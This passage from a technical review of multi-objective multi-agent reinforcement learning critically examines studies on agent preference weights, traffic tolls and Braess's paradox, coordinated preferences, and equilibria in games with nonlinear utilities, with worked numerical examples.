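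$$\frac{\alpha}{N}\,\omega_{i,j}\Big(\mathbf{g}_{i,j} - \sum_k \omega_{i,k}\,\mathbf{g}_{i,k}\Big) \cdot \mathbf{h}.$$

An objective gains weight if the product of its direction and $\mathbf{h}$, written $\mathbf{g}_{i,j} \cdot \mathbf{h}$, is larger than the weighted average of these products across the agent's objectives. Suppose an agent's weights are 0.35 on the task and 0.65 on energy, and the products are 4 for the task and 1 for energy. The weighted average is 2.05, so the weight on the task rises and the weight on energy falls.

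The dynamic version, MIRL-D, replaces the fixed vector with a small network that calculates new weights at every step from the agent's observations. The policy network also takes these weights as input. An agent can therefore emphasise the task at one moment and energy at the next, while the team's weights stay the same.

It isn't obvious that individual weights should help, because credits computed with the team's weights already measure how each agent's action affects the team's goal. Individual weights can only change the path that learning takes. They might help agents with a shared network to stop behaving alike, or help the team leave a poor joint policy. But an agent whose weights stay different from the team's keeps learning towards a different trade-off. The meta-gradient has to correct this, and in Xia and Herrmann's experiments it accounts for only the effect of the latest update.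 In their examples from training, the agents' weights start together and then diverge.

### Four particle tasks

Xia and Herrmann tested MIRL on four tasks in which simple agents move around a plane for 25 steps:

- In Spread, three agents cover three landmarks and avoid collisions.
- In Formation, three agents space themselves evenly on a circle around a landmark.
- In Line, three agents space themselves evenly between two landmarks.
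- In Reference, two agents must each reach a landmark that only the other agent knows, so they have to communicate.

Each task has two objectives, earning its original reward and saving energy. The energy used in a step is the square of the force an agent applies. In Reference, messages use energy too. A message has up to ten parts that use 0.2 each, so the longest message uses 2, as much as moving with full force along both axes. The team reward is the average of the agents' reward vectors.

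Every method had 5 million steps per task for each of three random seeds. Like MOMAPPO, all the methods except MO-MIX trained a separate team for each of the 21 weightings, so each team had about 238,000 steps, or 9,500 episodes. MO-MIX used all 5 million steps to train its single network. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the hypervolume.

| Method | Spread | Formation | Line | Reference |
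|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent PPO | 1,223 ± 15 | 1,360 ± 10 | 1,245 ± 70 | 1,844 ± 24 |
| PPO, shared critic of observations | 1,434 ± 52 | 1,815 ± 40 | 1,697 ± 14 | 2,082 ± 28 |
| PPO, shared critic of observations and actions | 1,512 ± 19 | 1,975 ± 40 | 1,697 ± 9 | 2,413 ± 37 |
| MO-COMA | 1,570 ± 9 | 2,179 ± 23 | 1,959 ± 26 | 2,567 ± 22 |
| MIRL-S | 1,581 ± 30 | 2,187 ± 8 | 1,957 ± 22 | 2,587 ± 28 |
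| MIRL-D | 1,595 ± 20 | 2,196 ± 16 | 1,966 ± 24 | 2,587 ± 28 |
| MO-MIX (discrete actions) | 1,213 ± 131 | 1,526 ± 334 | 1,239 ± 433 | 2,016 ± 70 |

### How much each part adds

On Spread, hypervolume rises from 1222.55 for independent PPO to 1570.08 for MO-COMA and 1594.55 for MIRL-D. About 290 of the total gain of 372 comes from giving PPO a shared critic that sees every agent's observations and actions. Switching from that version to MO-COMA adds 58, and MIRL-D's individual weights add 24.

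The gain from the shared critic is far larger than the variation between seeds on every task. MO-COMA's lead over the better PPO version is also clear, at 4% to 15%. It is less clear that counterfactual credit explains this lead, because the methods also differ in their networks, learning rates and batch sizes. MO-COMA's policy network has a recurrent layer, which lets agents remember earlier observations, while Xia and Herrmann list only ordinary layers for PPO. A fairer test would keep MO-COMA's networks and settings and remove only the counterfactual baseline. The table also doesn't show whether the vector form of the credit helps, because it includes no scalar version of COMA.

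The evidence for individual weights is weak. MIRL-D's lead over MO-COMA is 1.6% on Spread and less than 1% on the other tasks. Even on Spread, Welch's t-test on the published means and standard deviations gives a p-value of about 0.16. MIRL-D has the highest mean on all four tasks, which is mildly encouraging, but if the two methods were equally good, it would beat MO-COMA on all four about one time in 16. MIRL-S is slightly behind MO-COMA on Line. MIRL-D also has an extra network and an extra input to its policy, so a small gain might come from those rather than the meta-gradient.

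Each MIRL policy update needs a second batch of experience to evaluate the first. If both batches count towards the budget, MIRL makes about half as many policy updates as MO-COMA and still does at least as well on most tasks. More seeds and longer training might therefore show a clearer advantage for MIRL.

The other measures don't change this conclusion much. Expected utility on Spread is 39.85 for MO-COMA and 40.14 for MIRL-D, with standard deviations of 0.08 and 0.25. These values are positive although neither reward ever is, so the returns must have been shifted from their original units. The percentage differences in hypervolume likewise depend on the reference point. MIRL-D's solutions on Spread were less evenly spaced, with an average sparsity of 12.08 against 1.20 for MO-COMA, although this varied a lot between seeds.

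MO-MIX's low scores are weak evidence about whether one network can handle all weightings. Xia and Herrmann gave it only five discrete moves: stay, left, right, down and up. This is a particular handicap when energy is an objective. Energy use grows with the square of the force, so applying half the force for twice as many steps uses half the energy. MO-MIX can't reduce its force this way if each move has a fixed force. Its results also varied greatly between seeds, which suggests unstable training. A fair comparison would give every method the same five moves, or test MIRL against a method that handles continuous actions, such as MOMA-AC.

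Xia and Herrmann also hoped to infer the agents' roles from the individual weights, but they acknowledge that these tasks don't separate roles clearly enough to test this. An agent with a high weight on energy might be leaving the work to its teammates, or it might already be close to its landmark. The tasks also have only two or three agents, so credit assignment is relatively easy. The beach problem would be a harder test because it has up to 100 agents and two types of tourist that affect the mixture differently.

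## Drivers who weigh time and cost differently

Each driver in road traffic has a separate trip, with its own travel time and tolls, and may privately decide how much a minute is worth. Drivers have no common standard like the team weights in Xia and Herrmann's MIRL.

### A shortcut that slows everyone down

MOMAland includes a route-choice environment in which each driver picks a route and receives their own reward vector of [-time, -toll]. Felten and colleagues tested it with 4,200 drivers travelling from $s$ to $t$ on a small network that shows Braess's paradox, where an extra road makes traffic worse. The three routes are $s$–$v$–$t$, $s$–$w$–$t$, and $s$–$v$–$w$–$t$, which uses a shortcut from $v$ to $w$.

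Several sets of road times produce the averages that Felten and colleagues report. In the following set, $x$ is the number of drivers on a road:

- $s$ to $v$, and $w$ to $t$: $6x/4200$ each
- $s$ to $w$, and $v$ to $t$: 12 each, however many drivers use them
- $v$ to $w$, the shortcut: 6

If half the drivers go through $v$ only and half through $w$ only, each congested road carries 2,100 drivers and takes 3. Every trip then takes 3 + 12 = 15, which is the lowest possible average, or social optimum. But a driver who switches to the shortcut needs only 3 + 6 + 3 = 12. If everyone switches, each congested road takes 6 and every trip takes 6 + 6 + 6 = 18. No driver can do better by switching back alone, since the other routes also take 6 + 12 = 18. This is a Nash equilibrium, but trips take 20% longer than at the optimum, and closing the shortcut would help every driver.

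### Charging drivers for the delay they cause

A marginal-cost toll charges each driver for the delay that the driver causes to others. If a road with $x$ drivers takes time $f(x)$, the toll is

$$\tau(x) = x\, f'(x).$$

On a congested road, one more driver delays each of the others by 6/4200, so the toll is $6x/4200$, the same as the travel time. The other roads have no toll because extra drivers don't slow them down. At the even split, the shortcut route takes 12 units of time and has 6 in tolls, while the other routes each take 15 units of time and have 3 in tolls. Time and tolls add up to 18 on every route, so a driver who values a unit of time and a unit of money equally has no reason to switch.

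The toll works much like the difference reward in the beach problem. With thousands of drivers, a driver's own time plus the toll is almost exactly the amount by which that driver increases everyone's total travel time. Calculating a difference reward requires the formula for the whole system, but a driver can often calculate the toll alone. Ramos, da Silva and colleagues show this in *Toll-based reinforcement learning for efficient equilibria in route choice* (2020) for roads whose travel time is $f = F + p\,x^\beta$, where $F$ is the time on an empty road, $x$ is the number of drivers using the road, and $p$ and $\beta$ are constants. The toll is then $\beta(f - F)$, so a navigation device needs only the time the trip took, the time it would have taken on empty roads, and $\beta$. Ramos and colleagues prove that Q-learners paying such tolls converge to the social optimum in the limit. On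 realistic road networks, their method reduced congestion by 9.1% on average. Their reward assumes that all drivers weigh time and toll equally, because it simply adds the two.

### What happens as the weights change

Felten and colleagues varied this assumption. They gave all 4,200 drivers the same weights and let each learn independently. Each driver kept one estimate per route and, after each trip, moved the estimate for the chosen route halfway towards the weighted reward. When all the weight was on time, the drivers settled on the shortcut and their average time was 18. A weight of 0.1 on cost reduced the average, and a weight of 0.5 or more reduced it to 15.

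The road times above predict the same pattern. Let $w$ be the weight on cost and $q$ the share of all drivers on each congested road. A driver at $v$ can finish the trip on the fixed road, at a weighted cost of $12(1-w)$, or take the shortcut and the second congested road, at $6(1-w) + 6q$. The two are equal when $q = 1 - w$. For $w$ up to 0.5, a share of $1 - 2w$ of the drivers therefore takes the shortcut, and the average travel time is

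$$18 - 12\,w(1-w).$$

| Weight on cost | Drivers on the shortcut | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 18 |
| 0.1 | 80% | 16.9 |
| 0.3 | 40% | 15.5 |
| 0.5 or more | 0% | 15 |

The curve would be the same if the congested roads took $3 + 6x/4200$, the other two roads took 9, and the shortcut took no time.

Too much weight on cost does no harm here, because the remaining routes are symmetric once the shortcut is empty. This result is specific to the network. Ramos and colleagues describe a simpler one with ten drivers and two roads. The first road always takes 10, and the second takes a time equal to the number of drivers on it. Without tolls, everyone takes the second road and the average travel time is 10. With equal weights on time and toll, five drivers take each road and the average is 7.5. But with a weight of 0.7 on cost, only three drivers would take the second road, and the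 average would rise to 7.9. With all the weight on cost, nobody would use it and the average would be 10 again.

Average travel time also leaves out tolls. On the Braess network with equal weights, drivers save 3 in time but pay 3 in tolls, so they are no better off than on the congested, toll-free roads unless the authority returns the money.

Refunds matter more when drivers weigh time and money differently. Suppose half of them care only about time and the other half weigh time and money equally. The first group takes the shortcut, and the second splits evenly between the other two routes. Each congested road then carries 75% of the drivers and has a travel time of 4.5.

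| | Time | Toll | Time plus toll |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers who care only about time | 15 | 9 | 24 |
| Drivers who weigh both equally | 16.5 | 4.5 | 21 |

The first group is better off than on the free roads, where the cost was 18, because it ignores the toll. The second group is worse off because its cost rises to 21. The average time falls to 15.75. An equal refund of 6.75 per driver would lower the second group's cost to 14.25, so everyone would gain.

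### Weights that help a team

A driver's weights in traffic reflect what the driver wants, but in a cooperative team, a designer can also give agents different weights purely to coordinate them. *Learning Coordinated Preference for Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* illustrates this with two autonomous cars at a junction without traffic lights. The cars may crash if both put most weight on speed, or both sit and wait if they put most weight on safety, so it would be better for one to hurry and the other to yield.

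The paper's algorithm, PCMA, gives all agents a scalar team reward, usually for completing the task, and gives each agent its own vector of guiding rewards. If $J_{\text{team}}$ is the expected team return and $\mathbf{J}_i$ the expected return vector from agent $i$'s guiding rewards, an agent with weight vector $\mathbf{p}_i$ maximises

$$U_i = J_{\text{team}} + \mathbf{p}_i \cdot \mathbf{J}_i .$$

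The user cares only about $J_{\text{team}}$. At each step, a network called the preference planner maps the agent's observation to a probability distribution over weight vectors. The agent draws its weights from this distribution, and its policy network chooses an action based on the observation and the weights. Both networks learn with PPO. The policy learns from the team's advantage plus a small multiple of the agent's own weighted advantages. The planner learns from the team's advantage and a bonus for weights that differ between agents.

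A theorem in the paper explains why different weights might help. Let entry $k$ of a vector $\mathbf{b}_i$ measure how much a small step by agent $i$ towards its own objective $k$ would also help the team. With a small learning rate $\eta$ and $N$ agents, one update raises the team's return by at least

$$\eta \sum_i \|\nabla_i J_{\text{team}}\|^2 + \eta N\big(\bar{\mathbf{p}} \cdot \bar{\mathbf{b}} + \kappa D\big),$$

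apart from terms that shrink faster than $\eta$. Here $\nabla_i$ is the gradient with respect to agent $i$'s policy, the bars mark averages over agents, and $D$ measures how far apart the agents' weights are. The theorem requires a positive constant $\kappa$ such that, for every agent whose weights differ from the average,

$$(\mathbf{p}_i - \bar{\mathbf{p}}) \cdot (\mathbf{b}_i - \bar{\mathbf{b}}) \geq \kappa\,\|\mathbf{p}_i - \bar{\mathbf{p}}\|^2 .$$

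The argument depends mainly on the assumption that agents put extra weight on the objectives where they are unusually useful to the team. PCMA's diversity bonus doesn't enforce this, because it rewards any difference in weights.

In an example from the paper's appendix, two agents each choose a position on a line. The team's goal is for agent 1 to stand one unit to the right of agent 2, with their midpoint at zero. Each agent has two guiding objectives, one pulling it towards +1 and the other towards -1.

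| Weights of agent 1 | Weights of agent 2 | Team return at equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | -1.5625 |
| (0.75, 0.25) | (0.25, 0.75) | -1.5 |
| (0.25, 0.75) | (0.75, 0.25) | -1.75 |

The first row is the best result with shared weights, and the second is the best possible result. The third has as much diversity as the second, but its result is worse than the first.

The paper also proves that the policies stay close to the moving equilibrium if the weights change slowly. If the weights move by at most $\delta$ per update, and each update multiplies the policies' distance to the current equilibrium by at most $\rho < 1$, that distance is eventually at most $C\delta/(1-\rho)$. Here $C$ bounds how far the equilibrium moves per unit change in the weights. The proof assumes that each update shrinks the distance, which is often the hard part to prove in multi-agent learning,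 and the result applies only near an equilibrium.

### Coordinated weights in experiments

Across three seeds, PCMA matched or beat MAPPO, independent PPO and MADDPG on most measures in eight cooperative tasks. In a task where two agents had to cover two landmarks, PCMA succeeded in every test episode, while MAPPO succeeded in 80%. In MOMAland's Catch environment, where drones chase a target that tries to escape, PCMA succeeded 94% of the time, MADDPG 87% and MAPPO 53%.

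The landmark task favours PCMA because its two objectives are the agent's distances to the two landmarks. The baselines weighted these equally, and every point on the straight line between two landmarks has the same total distance to them. Their guiding reward therefore didn't favour going to either landmark, while unequal weights lead an agent to one of them. PCMA also did better than versions with random weights or with the same weights for both agents, which is a more convincing result, but the paper reports this comparison only for the landmark task.

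The driving experiment simulated an unsignalled four-way junction in CARLA, with up to ten cars at a time. Each car followed a fixed route and controlled only its target speed, up to 45 km/h, with no built-in collision avoidance. Cars from the north and east started with weights of 0.6 on efficiency and 0.4 on safety, and cars from the south and west started with the reverse. The algorithm was a variant of PCMA built on the continuous-action algorithm SAC (soft actor-critic). It learned to shift each car's initial weights according to what the car observed, instead of using a preference planner. In a second setting, an extra term encouraged the two groups to keep their weights at least 0.25 apart.

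| Setting | Method | Completed trips (%) | Collisions (%) | Completed trips per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without separation | SAC | 68.6 ± 1.9 | 31.4 ± 1.9 | 1,692 ± 46 |
| | MAPPO | 55.4 ± 4.7 | 42.5 ± 3.5 | 1,417 ± 100 |
| | PCMA variant | 69.6 ± 1.2 | 30.4 ± 1.2 | 1,716 ± 29 |
| With separation | SAC | 67.9 ± 0.7 | 32.1 ± 0.7 | 1,674 ± 17 |
| | MAPPO | 42.1 ± 30.3 | 23.3 ± 17.6 | 1,066 ± 759 |
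| | PCMA variant | 68.0 ± 2.2 | 23.3 ± 8.3 | 1,192 ± 291 |

Only the PCMA variant used the separation term, so the two SAC rows repeat the same experiment, as do the two MAPPO rows. Without separation, the variant's lead over SAC is one percentage point, which is within the variation between three seeds. With separation, it had fewer collisions than SAC but 29% fewer completed trips per hour. About 9% of its cars neither crashed nor finished, so some were probably still waiting when the test ended. This looks more like general caution than a better division of roles. The initial weights could not have settled every conflict, because cars from the north and east started with the same weights and can cross each other's paths.

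### Agents with private utility functions

When weights represent users' preferences, the designer can't change them to improve coordination. Each agent must respond to others whose weights it may not know. *Achieving Equilibrium under Utility Heterogeneity* models this as a Bayesian game in which each agent's private information is its observation and weights. In a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, no agent can gain by changing only its own policy, given its private information and its beliefs about the others' weights and policies.

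In the paper's first solution, every agent receives everyone's weights before acting, which requires communication. The second, the agent-attention framework, assumes that an agent's weights are a function of its observation, $\mathbf{w}_i = g_i(o_i)$. For example, a traveller who is running late cares mostly about arriving on time, while one who books far in advance wants a cheap ticket. During training, a central critic receives the observations, actions and weights of all agents. After training, each agent acts on its own observation without communicating.

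The critic has to work out which other agents matter to agent $i$, and it uses attention for this. It first turns each agent $j$'s observation, action and weights into a list of features, and from these calculates a query $\mathbf{q}_j$, a key $\mathbf{k}_j$ and a value $\mathbf{v}_j$. It then combines the values into a summary for agent $i$:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(\mathbf{q}_i \cdot \mathbf{k}_j/\sqrt{d_h})}{\sum_m \exp(\mathbf{q}_i \cdot \mathbf{k}_m/\sqrt{d_h})}, \qquad \mathbf{z}_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,\mathbf{v}_j ,$$

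where $d_h$ is the length of the query. If the scaled products for three agents are 2, 0 and 0, the first agent gets 79% of the attention and the other two get 11% each. The critic has eight such attention units in parallel. From their combined output, it estimates a separate value vector for each agent, and each agent's policy then follows the gradient of $\mathbf{w}_i \cdot \mathbf{Q}_i$.

### Is knowledge of the others' weights necessary?

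The paper's central theoretical claim is about when a Bayesian Nash equilibrium exists. Such an equilibrium supposedly can't be defined if agents know only that the others' weights are uniformly random. If the weights are a continuous function of each agent's observation, an equilibrium exists, given the usual conditions that the sets of possible actions and observations are compact and the rewards are continuous.

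The first part is wrong, and the two commuters choosing between a taxi and a train are a counterexample. Suppose each commuter's weight on cost is uniformly random between 0 and 1, and neither knows the other's. If each takes the taxi whenever their own weight is below a threshold $c$, the other takes it with probability $c$. The taxi's expected utility is then $-10 - 10w(1-c)$ and the train's is $-30 + 25w$. These are equal at $w = c$ when $2c^2 - 7c + 4 = 0$, which gives $c \approx 0.72$. If both commuters use this threshold, neither can gain by changing strategy, so their strategies form a Bayesian Nash equilibrium. Each needs to know only the other's strategy and the distribution of the other's weight.

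The proof wrongly assumes that an agent who doesn't know another's weights can't average over them. Bayesian games are designed for this situation. If that assumption held, it would also undermine the second part, because an agent that can't see another's observation can't see the weights that follow from it either. The second part is a standard existence result for a game with one simultaneous choice, and it doesn't show that the learning algorithm reaches an equilibrium.

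### What the attention experiments measured

The experiments covered four MOMAland environments and five particle tasks, with ten seeds each. Each agent's weights were a fixed linear function of its observation. The table shows average utility across agents in some of the environments.

| Environment | Agent attention | All weights visible | Own weights only | Scalar rewards (MADDPG) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
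| Walkers | -25.8 ± 6.8 | -31.4 ± 21.1 | -102.4 ± 0.0 | -100.9 ± 0.1 |
| Catch | 528.1 ± 26.7 | 255.9 ± 91.4 | 161.0 ± 2.4 | 397.8 ± 2.7 |
| Escort | 613.8 ± 90.8 | 569.9 ± 0.6 | 290.0 ± 3.4 | 316.0 ± 7.4 |
| Spread | -53.8 ± 0.6 | -128.3 ± 38.7 | -130.7 ± 25.9 | -198.0 ± 42.8 |

Agent attention had the highest average utility in all nine environments and the largest hypervolume in six. The walkers learned the task only with the two methods that used every agent's weights.

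These results are strong, but they don't isolate the benefit of knowing the other agents' weights. Agents that saw all the weights while acting did worse than agents with attention, and in Catch they also did worse than agents trained on scalar rewards. Much of the advantage may therefore come from the attention network itself. A version of that network without the other agents' weights would test this. It might do nearly as well, because the critic receives every observation and could learn to infer the weights from them.

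High average utility is also not evidence of an equilibrium. In the Braess network, drivers who care only about time are at an equilibrium when their average travel time is 18, not 15. To test for an equilibrium, one could retrain one agent while holding the others fixed and measure how much it gains. The paper doesn't report such a test.

### Reasons to hide or misreport weights

In PCMA, nobody has a reason to lie about the weights, because they are internal settings that serve a shared goal. The agent-attention framework keeps weights private only after training, because the critic needs every agent's weights during training. This works in a simulation with one owner, but competing companies might refuse to share their weights or share false ones. Felten and colleagues point out that agents with individual utilities may try to model each other's preferences to gain an advantage, which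 can give agents a reason to hide their own. They suggest negotiation and social contracts as possible solutions.

If tolls depend on the weights drivers report, a driver can gain by lying. An authority could multiply the toll of a driver with weight $w$ on cost by $(1-w)/w$, so that the driver counts delay to others as much as their own. Suppose all drivers on the Braess network have a weight of 0.2, so their tolls are four times the standard ones. At the even split, an honest driver has a weighted cost of 14.4 on every route. A driver who claims a weight of 0.8 pays a quarter of the standard toll and can take the shortcut at a weighted cost of 9.9. If everyone made the same claim, the average travel time would rise from 15 to 17.3.

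*Toll-Based Learning for Minimising Congestion under Heterogeneous Preferences* (Ramos, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2020) presents GTQ-learning, an algorithm for drivers who weigh time and money differently. It includes a mechanism to enforce truthful reports of these preferences. In experiments, it minimised congestion on realistic road networks. The Farama Foundation's *MO-RouteChoice* page says that MOMAland's route-choice code comes from this work, but the two toll options it lists are standard marginal-cost tolls and tolls on randomly chosen roads.

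Which lie helps a driver most depends on how others will use the report. A driver facing personal tolls benefits from claiming to care about money, while a car at a junction benefits from claiming to be in a hurry if the other cars will then yield. Some lies help everyone. Suppose the two commuters both have a weight of 0.7 on cost and are stuck taking the train. If Y claims a weight of 0.5, X will expect Y to take the taxi whatever X does. X will then take the taxi too, and both will be better off than on the train.

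An authority can also set tolls without asking drivers for their preferences. In *Online Learning for Traffic Routing under Unknown Preferences*, Jalota, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2022) note that tolls often depend on complete information about drivers' trips, and they study how to set tolls by online learning when drivers' preferences are unknown. Drivers then have no report to falsify, but they could still choose routes to influence future tolls. With 4,200 drivers, this would hardly be worthwhile, because one person's choice barely changes the traffic on any road. At a junction with two cars, however, each car's behaviour is half of the evidence, so pretending to be in a hurry may benefit a driver.

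## A two-player game in which the learners never settle

Drivers with linear utility functions always have an equilibrium, even if they fail to reach it. Their weights turn the vector game into an ordinary one, and John Nash proved in 1951 that every ordinary game with finitely many players and actions has at least one equilibrium if the players may randomise. Under SER, where the utility function applies to the average payoff vector, nonlinear utilities remove this guarantee. *A Utility-Based Analysis of Equilibria in Multi-Objective Normal Form Games* (Rădulescu, Mannion and colleagues, 2020) showed this with a small game called the (Im)balancing act.

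Two players each choose left (L), middle (M) or right (R), and both receive the same payoff vector:

| | Player 2: L | Player 2: M | Player 2: R |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: L** | (4, 0) | (3, 1) | (2, 2) |
| **Player 1: M** | (3, 1) | (2, 2) | (1, 3) |
| **Player 1: R** | (2, 2) | (1, 3) | (0, 4) |

Like the friends choosing a holiday, the players share a reward but value it differently. Their utility functions are

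$$u_1(\mathbf{p}) = p_1^2 + p_2^2, \qquad u_2(\mathbf{p}) = p_1\,p_2 .$$

Player 1 prefers lopsided payoffs and player 2 prefers balanced ones. The vector (4, 0) is worth 16 to player 1 and 0 to player 2, while (2, 2) is worth 8 to player 1 and 4 to player 2. Their interests are completely opposed because the two entries always add up to 4 and $(p_1+p_2)^2 = u_1 + 2u_2$, so $u_1 + 2u_2 = 16$ for every outcome and every average of outcomes.

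### Why SER leaves no equilibrium

Compared with L, playing M moves one unit of payoff from the first objective to the second, and playing R moves two. Let $a$ and $b$ be the average number of units that players 1 and 2 move. By mixing their actions, both can produce any number between 0 and 2. The expected payoff vector is $(4-a-b,\; a+b)$, and the utilities under SER are

$$u_1 = 8 + 2(a+b-2)^2, \qquad u_2 = 4 - (a+b-2)^2 .$$

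Player 2 wants $a+b$ to equal 2 and can always achieve this with $b=2-a$. Player 1 wants $a+b$ to be as far from 2 as possible. Player 1's best reply is $a=0$ if $b$ is below 1 and $a=2$ if $b$ is above 1. At $b=1$, $a=0$ and $a=2$ are equally good, and any value between them is worse. So $a$ must be 0 or 2 in any equilibrium. But if $a=0$, player 2 replies with $b=2$, and player 1 then prefers $a=2$. If $a=2$, player 2 replies with $b=0$, and player 1 then prefers $a=0$. The game therefore has no Nash equilibrium.

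The constant total gives a shorter proof that there is no equilibrium. Whatever fixed strategy player 2 uses, player 1 can get at least 10 by always playing L or always playing R. Player 2 can always get 4. An equilibrium would have to give both players at least these amounts, so the total would be at least $10 + 2 \times 4 = 18$, but the total is always 16.

### Why ESR has one

Under ESR, the utility function applies to each play, so replacing every vector with the two players' utilities gives an ordinary game, to which Nash's theorem applies.

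| | Player 2: L | Player 2: M | Player 2: R |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: L** | 16, 0 | 10, 3 | 8, 4 |
| **Player 1: M** | 10, 3 | 8, 4 | 10, 3 |
| **Player 1: R** | 8, 4 | 10, 3 | 16, 0 |

In one equilibrium, player 2 always plays M and player 1 tosses a coin between L and R. Against M, player 1 gets 10 from L or R and 8 from M, so player 1 gains nothing by changing. Against the coin toss, player 2 gets 3 from M and an average of 2 from L or R.

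The two criteria differ in how they treat randomness. If $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the total number of units moved, the ESR utilities are

$$8 + 2(a+b-2)^2 + 2\sigma^2 \quad\text{and}\quad 4 - (a+b-2)^2 - \sigma^2 .$$

The coin toss makes every outcome unbalanced, although the average is balanced. Each reward has a variance of 1, which gives utilities of 10 and 3. Under SER the variance terms disappear. The same strategies then average (2, 2), which gives player 1 a utility of only 8. Player 1 can get 10 by always playing L, as long as player 2 doesn't change strategy in response.

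### Learning with a numerical search

Rădulescu and colleagues tested what learners do in this game. Each learner stored an estimated payoff vector $\mathbf{Q}(a)$ for every action $a$. After playing $a$ and receiving payoff $\mathbf{p}$, it updated the estimate by

$$\mathbf{Q}(a) \leftarrow \mathbf{Q}(a) + \alpha\,[\mathbf{p} - \mathbf{Q}(a)],$$

with a learning rate $\alpha$ of 0.05. An episode is a single play, so the rule has no term for future rewards.

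An ordinary Q-learner would now choose the action with the highest value, but under SER the best reply may be a mixture. Suppose player 1 plays L three quarters of the time and R otherwise. Player 2 can expect (2.5, 1.5) from M and (1.5, 2.5) from R, each worth 3.75. A coin toss between M and R averages (2, 2), worth 4. The learners therefore used a numerical optimiser to search for the mixed strategy $\pi$ that maximises

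$$u\Big(\sum_a \pi(a)\,\mathbf{Q}(a)\Big),$$

and drew their actions from it. They also explored by acting at random, at first in 10% of episodes and then less and less often.

In 100 trials of 10,000 episodes, the players did not reliably settle on any joint strategy. They seemed to cycle among a few, most often (R, L), (L, R) and (M, M), where player 1's action comes first. All three give (2, 2), the result player 2 most prefers. Random exploration can't explain the cycling, because its probability had fallen below 0.001% by the end.

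### Adding an outside recommendation

Players who can't agree on independent strategies may still be able to follow advice. In Robert Aumann's (1974) correlated equilibrium, a device draws a joint action from a known distribution and tells each player only their own part. No player gains by ignoring the advice if the others follow it. In the game of Chicken, for example, two drivers head towards each other. Each gets 6 if both swerve and 0 if neither does. If only one swerves, that driver gets 2 and the other gets 7. In the mixed Nash equilibrium, each driver expects 4⅔. A device can raise this to 5¼ by advising both drivers to swerve half the time and, the rest of the time, advising one driver picked at random to swerve and the other to go straight.

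Under SER, the definition is ambiguous because a player could apply the utility function separately for each recommendation or once to the average over all recommendations. Rădulescu and colleagues define a single-signal equilibrium for the first case and a multi-signal equilibrium for the second. The single-signal version is meant for advice that lasts, such as an electricity price that stays fixed for an hour while households decide every ten minutes whether to run an appliance. The multi-signal version is meant for advice that changes with every play.

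For the (Im)balancing act, their device always recommends M to player 2. It recommends L to player 1 with probability 0.75 and R with probability 0.25. If player 1 judges each recommendation separately, L and R are worth 10 and M is worth 8, so following the advice is optimal. Player 2 gets 3.75 from M, 3.75 from R and 1.75 from L, so has no reason to switch.

In the experiments, the learners had to follow the advice for 500 episodes and could then choose freely. Those that judged each recommendation separately tried other actions for a while and then returned to the advice, but those that judged the average over all recommendations gradually stopped following it. Following the advice gives an average reward vector of (2.5, 1.5), which is worth 8.5 to player 1, who can get 10 by always playing L. No other recommendation scheme would help, because both players are judging the same average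 vector and the proof with the constant total still holds.

The single-signal result has a gap because the definition considers only switches to another single action. Player 2 can respond to the advice by mixing M and R equally, which is worth 4 instead of 3.75. This can't happen with scalar payoffs, where a mixture is never better than the best action in it. The problem disappears if the device recommends L and R to player 1 with equal probability, because M alone then gives player 2 the maximum of 4.

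Player 2 kept to M even though the learners were able to mix, possibly because it explored too little. It would have tried R at random only about 33 times on average. If its estimate for R started at zero, it would have needed about 42 tries before a mixture looked worthwhile.

Rădulescu and colleagues leave open whether single-signal equilibria always exist. If players can deviate to mixed strategies, the game without M has no such equilibrium. Player 2 will follow advice to play L only if player 1 is then certain to play R, and advice to play R only if player 1 is certain to play L. Every recommended pair would therefore be (R, L) or (L, R). But if player 1 were told to play L, it would know that player 2 was about to play R, and could switch to R to get 16 instead of 8.

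A lasting signal would also probably not stabilise play. If player 1's advice stayed at L, player 2 would receive (3, 1) every time and learn to play R. The device in the experiments drew new advice in every episode. Play was stable because player 1 judged the episodes with L separately from those with R, and so never counted them as balancing each other.

Advice can also help in games that have equilibria. In another three-action game with the same utility functions, about 95% of plays without advice ended at one of three stable outcomes, including one that was worse for both players than the other two. A device that recommended each of the two better outcomes half the time raised the average utilities from 13.98 and 4.38 to 14.99 and 5. These figures average the utilities of single plays. Under SER, the average payoff with advice, (3.5, 1.5), gives utilities of 14.5 and 5.25, which is still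 an improvement for both players.

### Which utility functions guarantee an equilibrium

Ropke, Roijers and colleagues (2022), in *On Nash Equilibria in Normal-Form Games with Vectorial Payoffs*, proved that an equilibrium exists under SER if every player's utility function is continuous and quasiconcave. A function is quasiconcave if a mixture of two vectors is never worse than the worse of the two:

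$$u(\lambda\mathbf{x} + (1-\lambda)\mathbf{y}) \geq \min\{u(\mathbf{x}),\, u(\mathbf{y})\} \quad \text{for } 0 \leq \lambda \leq 1 .$$

Linear functions and the lowest-score rule from Ingenious qualify. Player 2's product also qualifies, as long as payoffs aren't negative. Player 1's sum of squares doesn't, because (4, 0) and (0, 4) are worth 16 each and the point halfway between them, (2, 2), is worth 8.

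The proof treats every mixed strategy as a single action in a game with infinitely many actions. An older theorem guarantees an equilibrium in such games if each player's payoff is continuous and is quasiconcave in that player's own action. Quasiconcavity ensures that any mixture of two best replies is also a best reply. This fails in the (Im)balancing act, where player 1's best replies to $b=1$ are $a=0$ and $a=2$, but not the values between them. An equilibrium would have to lie at $a=b=1$, where player 1 is not playing a best reply. Player 2's utility function meets the condition, so one player with an unsuitable utility function is enough to remove every equilibrium.

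The condition is sufficient but not necessary. If neither player can choose R, the same utility functions give an equilibrium at (L, M), with utilities of 10 and 3. The theorem doesn't cover users who need a minimum on some objective, because their utility jumps at the threshold and so isn't continuous.

One might hope that convex utility functions, which favour extremes, would also guarantee an equilibrium if everyone had one. Ropke and colleagues give a counterexample in which both players use the sum of squares:

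| | Player 2: A | Player 2: B |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: A** | (2, 0); (1, 0) | (1, 0); (0, 2) |
| **Player 1: B** | (0, 1); (2, 0) | (0, 2); (0, 1) |

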